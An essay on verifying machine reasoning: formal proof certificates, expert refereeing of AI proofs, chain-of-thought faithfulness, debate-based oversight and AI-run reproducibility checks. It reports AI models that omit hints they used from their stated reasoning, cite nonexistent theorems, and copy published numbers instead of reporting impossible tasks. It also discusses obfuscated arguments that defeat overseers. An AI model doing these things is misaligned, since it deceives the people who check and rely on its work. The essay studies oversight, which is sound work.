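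For someone who thinks that a person must follow the argument, the hypothesis has gone from a well-supported conjecture to an extremely well-supported one, but nobody yet knows it to be true in Locke's sense. More runs of the checkers will not change that. Specialists can now put this position to a practical test by trying to work through the short version. If they succeed, the hypothesis will become known in the ordinary way, with the computer's certificate as additional support. If they try for years and fail, defenders of this position will have to say whether a theorem that mathematicians use every day can remain unproved forever.

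Reliabilists need an error rate for certificates. Every false proof described here came from people probing the kernel for weaknesses, which is encouraging, but the record for proofs written by AI models is short. OpenAI's October release could extend it, though Buzzard says that nobody has yet run all his tests on many of those papers. Suppose people ran them on 250 theorems, and independent experts then confirmed by reading or by new proofs that every certified theorem was true. That would put the rate of false certificates below about 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, if those theorems were typical. This figure would be useful but far too weak to support Sutherland's statement to Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", so his confidence has to come from knowing how the checkers work.

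People who think knowledge rests on trust can ask who is vouching for what. Alpöge cannot vouch for the whole argument, and his employer had listed on the stock market the day before he announced the proof, which gave outsiders a reason to be wary. The certificate largely removes the need to trust either of them. The Lean and Mathlib communities have said publicly that both the statement and the proof are correct, and their reputation would suffer if they were wrong. They can vouch for the checking, but nobody can yet explain to a colleague why a particular lemma is true.

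The view that people need only check the checker is strongest for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the statement is short, people wrote it in advance, and several different kernels accepted the proof. It is weaker for Axiom's classification theorem until somebody reads the definitions, and it gives no support to the main theorems of the 38 or so OpenAI papers whose code does not state them. "Checked in Lean" is therefore too vague to be very informative on its own. A journal could require authors to say which theorem the code proves, who has read its statement, and which checkers have accepted the exported proof.

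People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a certificate deserves the word "knowledge", so no experiment will decide that. But whether certificates are trustworthy is a factual question. The most damaging evidence would be a false theorem that passed all four of Buzzard's tests when nobody had tried to fool the checkers. Mathematicians who build on such a theorem might expose it by deriving a contradiction. To find a bad proof of a true theorem, people would need to read the proof or build another checker.

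## Can people judge machine reasoning that has no formal proof?

Buzzard's four tests work only for a claim that somebody has stated in Lean. A hospital that asks a language model whether to adopt a treatment, or a government that asks about the effects of a tax, gets an argument in ordinary language. Even in mathematics, many machine results come only as prose, including more than half of OpenAI's October papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 proofs in that release that needed repairs within four days (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

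Readers have to judge a machine's prose argument much as they would a colleague's. Mathematics is a good test of how well they do this, because specialists largely agree on what counts as a mistake. Specialists in medicine and policy often don't, so the mathematical results are probably closer to the best case than to the average one.

### What the First Proof referees caught

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. According to *First Proof* (2026), the organisers wanted questions that a mathematician had already solved but whose answers were not yet on the internet, so that no system could copy them. In February 2026 they published ten such problems, posted the answers in encrypted form and gave everyone a week to solve them.

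Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. The organisers of First Proof had not arranged any formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* says they soon found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, told Howlett that the models made mistakes that no human who knew the terms would make. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto complained that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

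For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialist referees. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems each had 24 hours, and no human help, to write ten solutions of up to 12 pages. The organisers hid the systems' identities behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three referees graded each solution. A solution with a gap could pass with "minor revisions" only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap without anyone needing to review the fix.

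The editors combined the referees' reports into these verdicts:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

A technical failure cost ProofCouncil its tenth answer. Of the other 39 solutions, 17 passed.

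The referees usually agreed with one another, and they caught some well-disguised failures. On a problem contributed by the geometer Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to one of his earlier papers a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the answer from it. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. Another solution, about a heat equation with random noise, cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. This hid the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

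Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions repeatedly handled routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that do not contain the claimed result. If the gaps are mostly at the hardest steps, a specialist can check those first. That would make checking easier than if a model could go wrong anywhere, as Tanswell and Berg warn. But referees can report only the mistakes they found, and tired readers are most likely to miss errors in routine passages, such as the tedious calculation Litt described. The pattern may therefore partly reflect where the referees looked.

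Correct solutions could also be hard to referee. One referee rated a UCLA solution essentially flawless technically but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line", because its technical steps were interleaved and unmotivated. On another problem, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" that turned out not to be in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

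Readers can also no longer rely on the quality of the writing to judge the mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, but that AI has broken this signal. In the second batch, referees found one rejected solution generally lucid although it lacked its most crucial step, and they agreed that one correct solution was too badly written to publish.

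In October, First Proof (2026) announced much better results for a third batch. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong answer could now score below zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) says the scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. Anthropic's entry solved three and submitted nothing on five. ProofCouncil's proofs were still often hard to read, and about a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

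These exercises are good evidence that specialists can judge short machine proofs of results that people have already proved. They do not show how many mistakes the specialists miss, because nobody has an answer key for the solutions that passed. The organisers could estimate this by mixing in proofs with planted errors.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. If all 30 referees worked through both days of the June meeting, they spent about a day and a half of expert time on each solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would take about 1,100 expert-days, even if none were longer than 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions for the third batch cost only $36 to produce. Some researchers already use fewer experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own system on the same ten problems and had a second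 language model compare the results with the published answers. It acknowledges that such grades are not reviews of the proofs.

The method is even harder to apply to longer arguments. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof has 1,147 pages, almost a hundred times First Proof's limit, and that OpenAI has shown it only to a committee of five physicists. The committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Until then, other specialists cannot help look for mistakes.

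### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A mathematician can check a complete proof without knowing how its author found it. But a doctor who reads a model's argument for a diagnosis cannot confirm every premise or repeat the weighing of the evidence, so it matters to her whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the diagnosis. Researchers call a model's chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer.

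The usual test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. Read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them, its rate of mentioning the hint is 25 per cent. Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, so careful experimenters also estimate how many switches would have happened without the hint.

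In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint and reported the results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both.

A single rate can also mislead. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model's written argument can be valid even if it omits a hint, just as a student who looked up the answer can still write out a valid solution. But her teacher would be wrong to conclude that she could solve the next problem without help, and people who rely on a model's explanation can make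 the same mistake.

Other researchers cut the chain of thought short, paraphrase it or insert an error, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they corrupt a step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. These experiments suggest that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and chain. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, its answer presumably depends on some of what it writes.

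Newer studies compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple programs trained to read information from that activity, to tell whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a second language model did after reading the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model.

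The experiment suggests that a reader of the text misses information that is present inside the model. It does not show that the model had made up its mind at the start and that the text had no effect on its answer. For example, a model may rely on hints when a question is hard, and a probe could be detecting that difficulty instead of a decision.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to recover some of that information. Their method, VERITAS, traces how the model's internal reasoning develops from one layer of the network to the next for each word of the chain, and describes it in words. A classifier then uses features of these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the method works across different datasets and model designs. It could show a reader where an explanation differs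 from the computation, but she would be relying on another program, which needs its own track record.

A chain of thought can also look faithful but omit a factor that affected the model's answer, and some models' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others'. Outsiders often don't see the full chain. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI released prompts for only ten of its October proofs, and that the "reasoning traces" it released for the same ten were compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

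So a chain of thought is better evidence that a bad reason influenced an answer than that none did. The doctor has good grounds for suspicion if it includes a bad reason, such as a patient's insurance status in a decision about treatment. When it includes only good reasons, she can check the argument but has little assurance that nothing else influenced the answer.

### Giving the judge an opponent

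Someone who cannot judge a whole argument may still be able to judge one step if told which step to look at. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second model to point out that step, in a scheme called debate that borrows from interactive proofs. Two models defend opposing answers. One sets out its argument in parts, and the other names the weakest part. The first then breaks that part into smaller ones, and they continue until they disagree on a point small enough for the human judge to decide.

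A long sum shows why this could work. Model A gives a false total for a column of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only a few additions. A then has to give a total for each half of the column. Because the grand total is wrong, either the two half totals do not add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one of them is wrong too. Model B only has to identify a false half total, while A has to support it by splitting that half again. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge looks up. A column of 17 million numbers would take 25 rounds.

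Early experiments were encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judges had not read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent without help, and a weaker model acting as judge was right 76 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent.

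One-sided advice did much worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that judges in a 2024 experiment agreed with a consultant more often when the consultant was a stronger model, and so became less accurate. This is probably the best argument for adding a second adviser, since it suggests that listening to only one model becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable.

But the judges in the story experiments lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Lacking ability is a different problem, since a layperson with a complete medical file may still be unable to interpret it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on many kinds of task in 2024, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results on other tasks were mixed.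 Consultancy is also a weak comparison, because the adviser was wrong half the time and few people would keep such an adviser.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Debate had no effect in two pairings. In those, the critic was about as good as the judge, and adding a critic reduced how often the judge checked the solution for itself by tens of percentage points. The judge accepted the criticism as testimony, as Hardwig's layperson accepts an expert's word.

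In that experiment, one independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is useful in practice, because a single critique takes little work to produce. But it doesn't quite fit the theory, which says the judge succeeds because the debaters keep narrowing the dispute. Perhaps these problems were small enough for a single objection to identify the fault. Arguments that need many rounds of narrowing would test the theory better.

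*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of competing. This did 6.3 per cent better than debate on average with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse with two stronger judges. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to judge a sophisticated debate, whereas strong judges learn from the debate. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, neither of them recent.

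An average can hide what a debate does to individual judgments. A judge who is right on 85 questions out of 100 both before and after a debate may have changed no answers, or may have corrected ten and got ten others wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore takes account of what judges believed beforehand, and its title states the difference it found between human and AI judges. Results varied a great deal among the AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though that drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Both models were right about 85 per cent of the time before the debate, so we can infer little from these figures about questions that are beyond the judge's ability.

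The same paper tested groups of three to seven judges, who either discussed the case or voted independently. If seven judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, because a clever argument has misled most of them, the majority is right about 29 per cent of the time. Voting therefore helps when judges are right more often than wrong. The benefit also depends on their mistakes being unrelated, which will not be the case for seven copies of one model.

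### When neither side can find the flaw

In the debate about the long sum, B could add up each half to see which was wrong, but some false arguments can't be checked this way. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Exactly one number between 2 and the square root of N divides N. A splits this range into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of N.

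B knows that one of these 1,000 assertions is false, because quick tests like Miller–Rabin can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. But to identify the false assertion and keep narrowing the stretch, B would have to factor N, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If B guesses a stretch, it will almost certainly choose one where A is right and lose the debate. The judge could run the quick test herself in this example, but no such test exists for a 1,000-step argument about climate policy.

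Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem for two models, A and B. A can divide a question into parts so that only one of the answers is wrong and neither model has a practical way to find it. If the judge requires B to point to the mistake, false arguments can win, but if she lets B say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, B can use the same reply against any long, correct argument.

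In prover-estimator debate, A, the prover, still divides the question into parts, but B, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of looking for the false one. A may then challenge B's estimate for one part as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

For the 600-digit number, B could say that each stretch has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. A cannot improve on this estimate for any particular stretch, because A doesn't know where the factor is either. But a 0.1 per cent chance of a factor in each of 1,000 stretches adds up to one expected factor, so the estimates give no reason to think that none of the stretches contains one, and A's argument fails even though nobody has located the flaw.

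The guarantee is a theorem about idealised players, and it holds only if an honest prover has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument from several independent drug trials may meet this stability assumption, since a slightly wrong estimate for one trial hardly changes the conclusion. A long deduction usually won't, even when it is correct, because B's small doubts about each step add up, just as a reader's small chances of error do. Stopping obfuscated arguments may therefore require judges to reject many sound ones. Long chains of strict deduction are, though, the arguments that a proof assistant handles best.

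### How to find out whether judges keep up

A direct test would keep the judges the same and make the reasoners stronger. The experimenters need to be able to confirm the answers without judging the arguments. They could use unpublished laboratory measurements, or mathematical claims with proofs checked in Lean, showing the judges only prose arguments. The judges should have all the information the models have, so that the test measures differences in ability. They should record an answer before hearing any argument, and the strongest model should defend the false answer about as often as the true one. Some judges should get only a single critique, so that the experimenters can see whether a full debate adds anything.

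Judging would scale if accuracy stayed level or rose with each stronger generation of models, on questions where unaided judges do little better than guess. The result would be more convincing if developers had trained the debaters to win, because in theory that training gives honest debaters an advantage. Judging would not scale if accuracy fell as the models improved, as it did with consultants, or if the gains disappeared once judges had the same information as the debaters. The most worrying result would be a growing share of debates in which the honest side identified an argument as false but could not locate the error.

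Such a test needs roughly 700 questions per judge, with separate questions for each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time and one who is right 85 per cent of the time. Experimenters can run it on protein structures and theorems. When the question is whether a drug's benefits are worth its side effects, there is no hidden answer to score judges against, and a debate can at most bring out evidence or objections they had overlooked.

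## What does repetition show when machines do the work?

People who cannot judge a machine's argument can still ask to see its result repeated. The philosopher John Norton's chapter *Replicability of Experiment* compares this demand to an audience calling "Do it again!" when a conjurer makes a coin vanish. The audience watches more closely the second time. But rerunning a saved computer file is like replaying a film of the trick, because it repeats the same result even if that result is wrong.

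### Three things to repeat

Suppose a researcher has a health survey and wants to know whether a certain diet improves sleep. She gives the survey to an AI agent, a language model that can write and run its own programs. The agent compares dieters with everyone else on 20 measures of sleep, finds that the dieters wake up less often at night, and saves the script for that one comparison. The researcher can now repeat three different things:

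- **The calculation.** She runs the script again on the same data and gets the same number every time.
- **The discovery.** She gives a fresh copy of the agent the same survey and the same question. It may choose another measure, or find nothing.
- **The finding.** She tests the claim by an independent route, such as a survey of new people or a night in a sleep laboratory.

If the diet does nothing, and each measure independently has one chance in 20 of showing a false improvement, the agent will find at least one improvement about 64 per cent of the time. The script will still run without errors. A second agent may well report a different benefit, and a new survey will show no improvement in night waking 19 times out of 20.

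Repeating the calculation tests reproducibility, and repeating the finding on new people tests replicability. Repeating the discovery lies between the two, and machines offer a new way to do it. A scientist cannot forget what she found and start again, but an agent can start without any memory of its earlier attempts, as many times as the budget allows. The volunteers who recompiled the Riemann proof repeated the check but not the search that produced the proof.

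*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson's finer scheme for work on the original data. A second analyst can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or try other reasonable analyses to see whether the conclusion holds.

### How often human results hold up

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. It succeeded with 39 or 47 per cent of them, depending on the criterion. The work took more than five years, according to *REPRO-Bench* (2025).

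The largest recent set of results comes from SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, all from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the three main studies:

| What the researchers repeated | Papers | Result |
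|---|---|---|
| The same analysis on the same data | 143 | 74% of papers gave at least roughly the original result, 54% precisely |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same data | 100 | 74% of analyses led to the original conclusion |
| A test of the same claim on other data | 164 | 49% of papers held up |

Researchers often could not try to repeat the analysis, because only 24 per cent of a sample of 600 papers had data available. They got at least roughly the original result for 91 per cent of papers when they had both data and code, and for 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

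The 91 per cent and 49 per cent figures come from different sets of papers, so we can't subtract one from the other. But another SCORE team found that measures of credibility were only weakly related. A paper that passes a rerun therefore seems only a little more likely than others to hold up on new data.

Tyner and 291 co-authors describe the tests on other data in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). The tests were typically large enough to have a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The median correlation between the variables studied still fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the new tests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

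The success rate also depends on what counts as success. It ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent across 13 criteria. The criterion that gave the highest rate pooled the new evidence with the old, so the original positive result counted towards its own confirmation.

These figures set a low standard for machines, since a machine could have half of its published claims fail on new data and still be about as reliable as these papers.

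### When the results disagree

Tyner and colleagues point out that no replication is exact. Suppose a US study from 2009 asked people about President Obama. Researchers who repeat it now have to decide whether to ask about Obama again or about the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the question matter to the claim. If the results differ, people often argue about whether the new study was a replication.

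The sociologist Harry Collins found a hard case of this in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, which meant either that Weber was wrong or that their detectors were not good enough. To know whether a detector was good, they had to know whether it ought to find waves, which they could learn only with a good detector. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls that he first described this problem in 1975 and later named it the experimenter's regress. Boyle and Huygens had faced the same problem when they blamed each other's air-pumps.

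Physicists settled the dispute by 1975, when they had agreed that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated, according to the science magazine Nautilus. They had more evidence than a count of which groups had found waves and which had not. Weber had reported signals that reached his detector and another group's at the same moment, but the groups had recorded their data four hours apart. Critics also fed artificial pulses of known strength into their own detectors to show that they would have noticed a real signal.

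The philosopher Allan Franklin argued that evidence of this sort avoids the regress. Collins replied that he never claimed replication is impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational. The lesson that remains is fairly modest and seems right. Repetition alone cannot settle a dispute if people judge each test only by whether it gives the result they expect, so they need some other way to check whether the test works.

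When an AI agent reanalyses a published study and gets a different answer, the agent may be wrong, the study may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) sorts these disagreements into 12 categories, including missing data, a mistake in the agent's statistics, a valid alternative estimate, a grading error, and an answer that the agent looked up instead of calculating.

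An agent can match a published result by copying it from the paper, so a match alone doesn't show that the agent reproduced the finding. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 221 tasks based on the data and code of 54 papers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because some of the material was missing, and the agents were supposed to report this. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the paper, Claude Code's score on the impossible tasks fell to 63 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the text. When the instructions also encouraged them to match the published results, Claude Code scored 70 per cent and Codex 60 per cent.

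Ten tasks with three attempts at each is a small sample. But an editor who relied on these agents would sometimes have received confirmation of a result that nobody could have calculated from the files. The impossible tasks, like the physicists' artificial pulses, let experimenters who already knew the right answer test whether the checkers were reliable.

### Mistakes that survive a rerun

A rerun repeats any mistake already in the file. A leading cause of error in machine learning is data leakage, in which a program trains on information it should not have during testing.

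Suppose a program learns to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. Its developers test it on 1,000 images, without noticing that 400 of them are copies of images it was trained on. If it gets every copy right and 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 76 per cent. Anyone who reruns the test will also get 76 per cent, but when a hospital uses the program on new patients, it will be right about 60 per cent of the time.

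*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) surveys leakage errors and reports them in 17 fields, where they affected around 300 papers. It treats leakage as a failure of reproducibility, but acknowledges that this use of the term is broader than the usual one, which covers only whether a paper's code and data give the same numbers again.

Leakage can also occur with language models because a study may be in the training data or the model may identify it from its title. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested their two agents on 28 social science papers from an older benchmark. Both agents got every task right when they could see the titles and authors' names, but when these were hidden, Claude Code got 88.9 per cent right and Codex 76.5 per cent. Some of the perfect score apparently came from answers the agents had found or memorised.

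When agents repeat an analysis, their answers also vary. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had models reanalyse 180 of the SCORE studies five times each. The spread of a model's estimates for a study generally resembled the spread among human analysts. Running an agent several times is therefore an easy way to find out how much a result depends on choices that a single run would not reveal.

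More runs do not remove every mistake, however. In nine runs, an agent reported the result of one statistical test, 15, as if it came from a different test. This produced an effect size of about 40,000, on a scale where 0.8 normally counts as large. Holtdirk and colleagues noticed the mistake because the effect size was absurd. If the same mistake had produced an effect size of 0.4, they might have taken the agreement between runs as confirmation.

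Sometimes outsiders cannot rerun the work. In May 2024 Nature published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the program's code. One of its reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, had repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind instead offered a website where people could request predictions. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest.

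According to a critic's account in Undark, Nature's editors replied that publishing research from private companies promotes the sharing and verification of knowledge, and that their policy lets them decide whether authors must release all their code. The critic asked how anybody could verify research without the tools to do so. In November, Google released the code and model weights for academic use, according to an update to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that they had to apply for the weights and could not use the program commercially.

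AlphaFold 3 was the opposite case to the sleep script. For six months outsiders could not repeat the paper's calculations because they did not have the code, but they could still test a prediction from the website against a laboratory measurement, as the blind trials had done for its predecessor. The missing code did prevent reviewers from checking how DeepMind had got its published scores, which is part of a reviewer's job.

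If a company withdraws a model altogether, the scripts the model wrote will still run and laboratories can still test its claims, but nobody can find out whether the model would make the same discovery again.

### Ten checkers with the same weaknesses

Ten models are a better check than one only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and language models often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models,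 even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who did not already know the law could not have told which one.

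Models may agree on a "wrong" answer without sharing a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a few questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same wrong option, and attributed the agreement to flaws in the test itself.

Simple algebra shows how much a panel of similar checkers is worth. Suppose n checkers each give a numerical rating. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they are spread, and the errors of any two checkers have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The error in the panel's average rating then has variance

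σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors of m checkers were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent ones (10/6.4). Adding another 90 raises this only to about 1.66. No number of them can raise it above about 1.67 (1/0.6), so two checkers with unrelated errors are worth more. If the correlation is only 0.1, ten checkers are worth about 5.3 independent ones.

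This formula requires a correlation, so the 60 per cent agreement rate can't be used in it. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. At that level, ten models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Kim and colleagues measured every model against the same human ratings, so if a person rated one résumé too harshly, all the models would seem too generous about it. The formula also describes an average of ratings, not the chance that all ten checkers will approve the same bad result.

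Once a few language models have checked a result, money is usually better spent on a different kind of check than on another model. This could be a laboratory measurement, a proof assistant or a person who has not seen the models' answers.

### The case for letting machines repeat the work

Machines could also make repetition much more common. *REPRO-Bench* cites one effort to reproduce 110 papers that involved 347 social scientists. But in 2025 the best agent it tested gave the right reproducibility score 21.4 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

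In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI system to rerun the analyses in papers from three leading political science journals. Of 384 papers, 109 had no public files and 24 depended on restricted data. The system exactly reproduced every main regression estimate in 237 of the remaining 251, or 94.4 per cent. It usually took less than ten minutes per paper. A language model directed the work and handled failures, but fixed programs did all the calculations, so the same version of the system gives the same numbers every time.

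Alizadeh and colleagues let agents do more of the work. Claude Code completed every task correctly for 78 per cent of the papers, compared with 36 per cent for Codex. The possible tasks all came from results that people had already reproduced, so these figures measure the agents' skill rather than the quality of social science.

Kohler and colleagues set a harder task, giving their agents the data and a description of the methods but not the original code or results. For the three best agents, 85 to 91 per cent of the estimates had the same sign (positive or negative) as the original. Most of the errors arose because the papers did not describe their methods fully. Boyle's readers had the same trouble with his air-pump. Agents could now warn authors about such gaps before publication.

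In the study by Holtdirk and colleagues, the main model reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of the studies for which it produced a usable estimate, but came close to the original effect size in only 24 per cent. Each run could cost at most $5, so running all 180 studies five times cost no more than $4,500.

Holtdirk and colleagues could also compare the model with human analysts on 82 studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95 per cent of these studies and the humans in 83 per cent, but this does not show that the model was the better judge. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original ones and at only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have kept the model closer to the original analysis, while the humans were free to choose their own. Giving the model only the abstract hardly changed its success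 rate, but abstracts usually state the main finding. Telling the model to be supportive or sceptical, however, made a difference of only four percentage points.

Other results are less encouraging. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams working without AI reproduced 94 per cent of the results, teams using ChatGPT as an assistant reproduced 91 per cent, and ChatGPT working largely on its own reproduced 37 per cent. The assisted teams also found fewer major errors than the teams without AI. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that took about 15 minutes to do a check that took an expert an hour, but its overall accuracy was only 43.3 per cent.

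All these systems reanalysed existing data. They can find a missing file, a coding mistake or a fragile conclusion, but they cannot show that an effect exists in people whom nobody has studied. Machines have so far been poor at forecasting this. Three automated methods in SCORE could not consistently predict which claims would replicate, whereas groups of people using the best methods were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. According to the Center for Open Science, it includes studies that failed to replicate, so an agent that confirms everything will do badly on it.

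Easier analysis can also weaken the standard. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors may prepare papers to pass an automated check without making the research sounder, and may use agents to try many analyses until one gives the answer they want. The sleep script could have come from such a search, and a journal that only reran it would not detect this.

### What a rule for machine work would have to require

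A journal that asks for "reproducible" machine research should make authors say whether they have repeated the calculation, the discovery or the finding, because each needs its own evidence.

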